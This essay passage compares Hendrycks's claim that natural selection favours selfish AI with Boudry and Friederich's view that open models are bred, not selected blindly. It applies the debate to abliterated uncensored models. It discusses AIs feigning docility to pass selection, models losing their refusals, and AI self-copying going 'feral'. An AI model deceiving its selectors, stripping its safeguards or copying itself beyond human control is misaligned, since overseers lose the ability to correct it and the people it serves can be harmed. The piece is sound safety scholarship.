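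Refusals in open models are closer to Harris's case, because users notice and react to them. Qwen's positions on Taiwan, which seem to spread as a side effect of the model's other qualities, are closer to Eicher's. Neither paper estimates its quantities from real AI systems, so neither can show how strong these effects are in practice.

### Natural selection or breeding

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. He expects competition between companies and between countries to favour systems that work with little supervision and weak constraints. An AI agent that must never break the law has fewer options than one that only has to avoid getting caught, so the second will sometimes do better. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish, meaning they pursue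 their own interests with little regard for people.

His argument mainly concerns future agents, but his conditions also cover open models. In the slides *Introduction to ML Safety*, Hendrycks (2024) counts running a downloaded model as copying it and fine-tuning it as modifying it, and says that differences between models affect how quickly people adopt them. In this sense, fitness in the model of uncensored use is close to popularity.

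Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows, because the conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Blind selection tends to produce selfish animals, but people have bred many dogs to be gentle and obedient. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

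On one definition, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this test AI systems are still domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. Their traits therefore depend on what those people want. Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous, since an army could select them for lethality, just as some people have bred dogs to fight.

Hendrycks's supporters can reply that an intelligent system might pretend to be docile to pass selection. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system with this motive would already be selfish, so the argument assumes what it is supposed to explain. They accept that deceptive AI could be catastrophic, but say that natural selection would be the cause only if selfishness built up gradually over many generations.

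More recently, the researchers Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry have drawn a similar distinction, according to Boudry's Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). They separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without human control. Dalla Riva's *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also makes claims about selection between language models that depend on explicit assumptions about heredity, variation and selection.

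Selection among open models is much closer to breeding than to natural selection, because people choose which model to edit, what to change, and whether to publish or download the result. Uncensoring is more deliberate than ordinary breeding, because makers of abliterated models directly change the trait they dislike instead of waiting for a suitable variant to appear.

Boudry and Friederich expect open-source development to mix traits freely between lines of descent, which would make it less like Darwinian evolution. But merges are rare among open models, which limits this mixing.

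Selection on open models resembles breeding, except that no single owner controls the stock. A developer sets a model's original values, but thousands of other people can select for something else. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which breeders pursue a definite goal, from unconscious selection, in which people favour certain animals without intending to change the breed. Both occur with open models. Abliteration is an example of methodical selection. Selection is unconscious when a user chooses Qwen for its quality and in doing so helps to spread Beijing's position on Taiwan.

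This weakens one of Boudry and Friederich's reasons for optimism. They note that aviation and nuclear power became safer in competitive markets because of regulation, liability and public demand for safety. But airline passengers want safe aircraft partly because they would be on board in a crash. Someone who uses an uncensored model for fraud harms other people, and so has no such reason to prefer a safer model. Users can even select against safeguards that would not inconvenience them much. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), a post summarising the paper, Boudry notes that consumers already complain that some cautious models are boring.

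Hendrycks is therefore partly right about open models, because weaker constraints can be an advantage where users want them. But his prediction that models will become selfish does not follow, because a model that has lost its refusals usually obeys its user more readily. The main danger is that it will obey somebody who wants to cause harm.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the danger would change if AI systems began to copy themselves and compete for resources without human supervision. They compare this to domestic animals going feral. The advantage s would then depend on what helped a model obtain computing power and copy itself, whether or not users liked the result.
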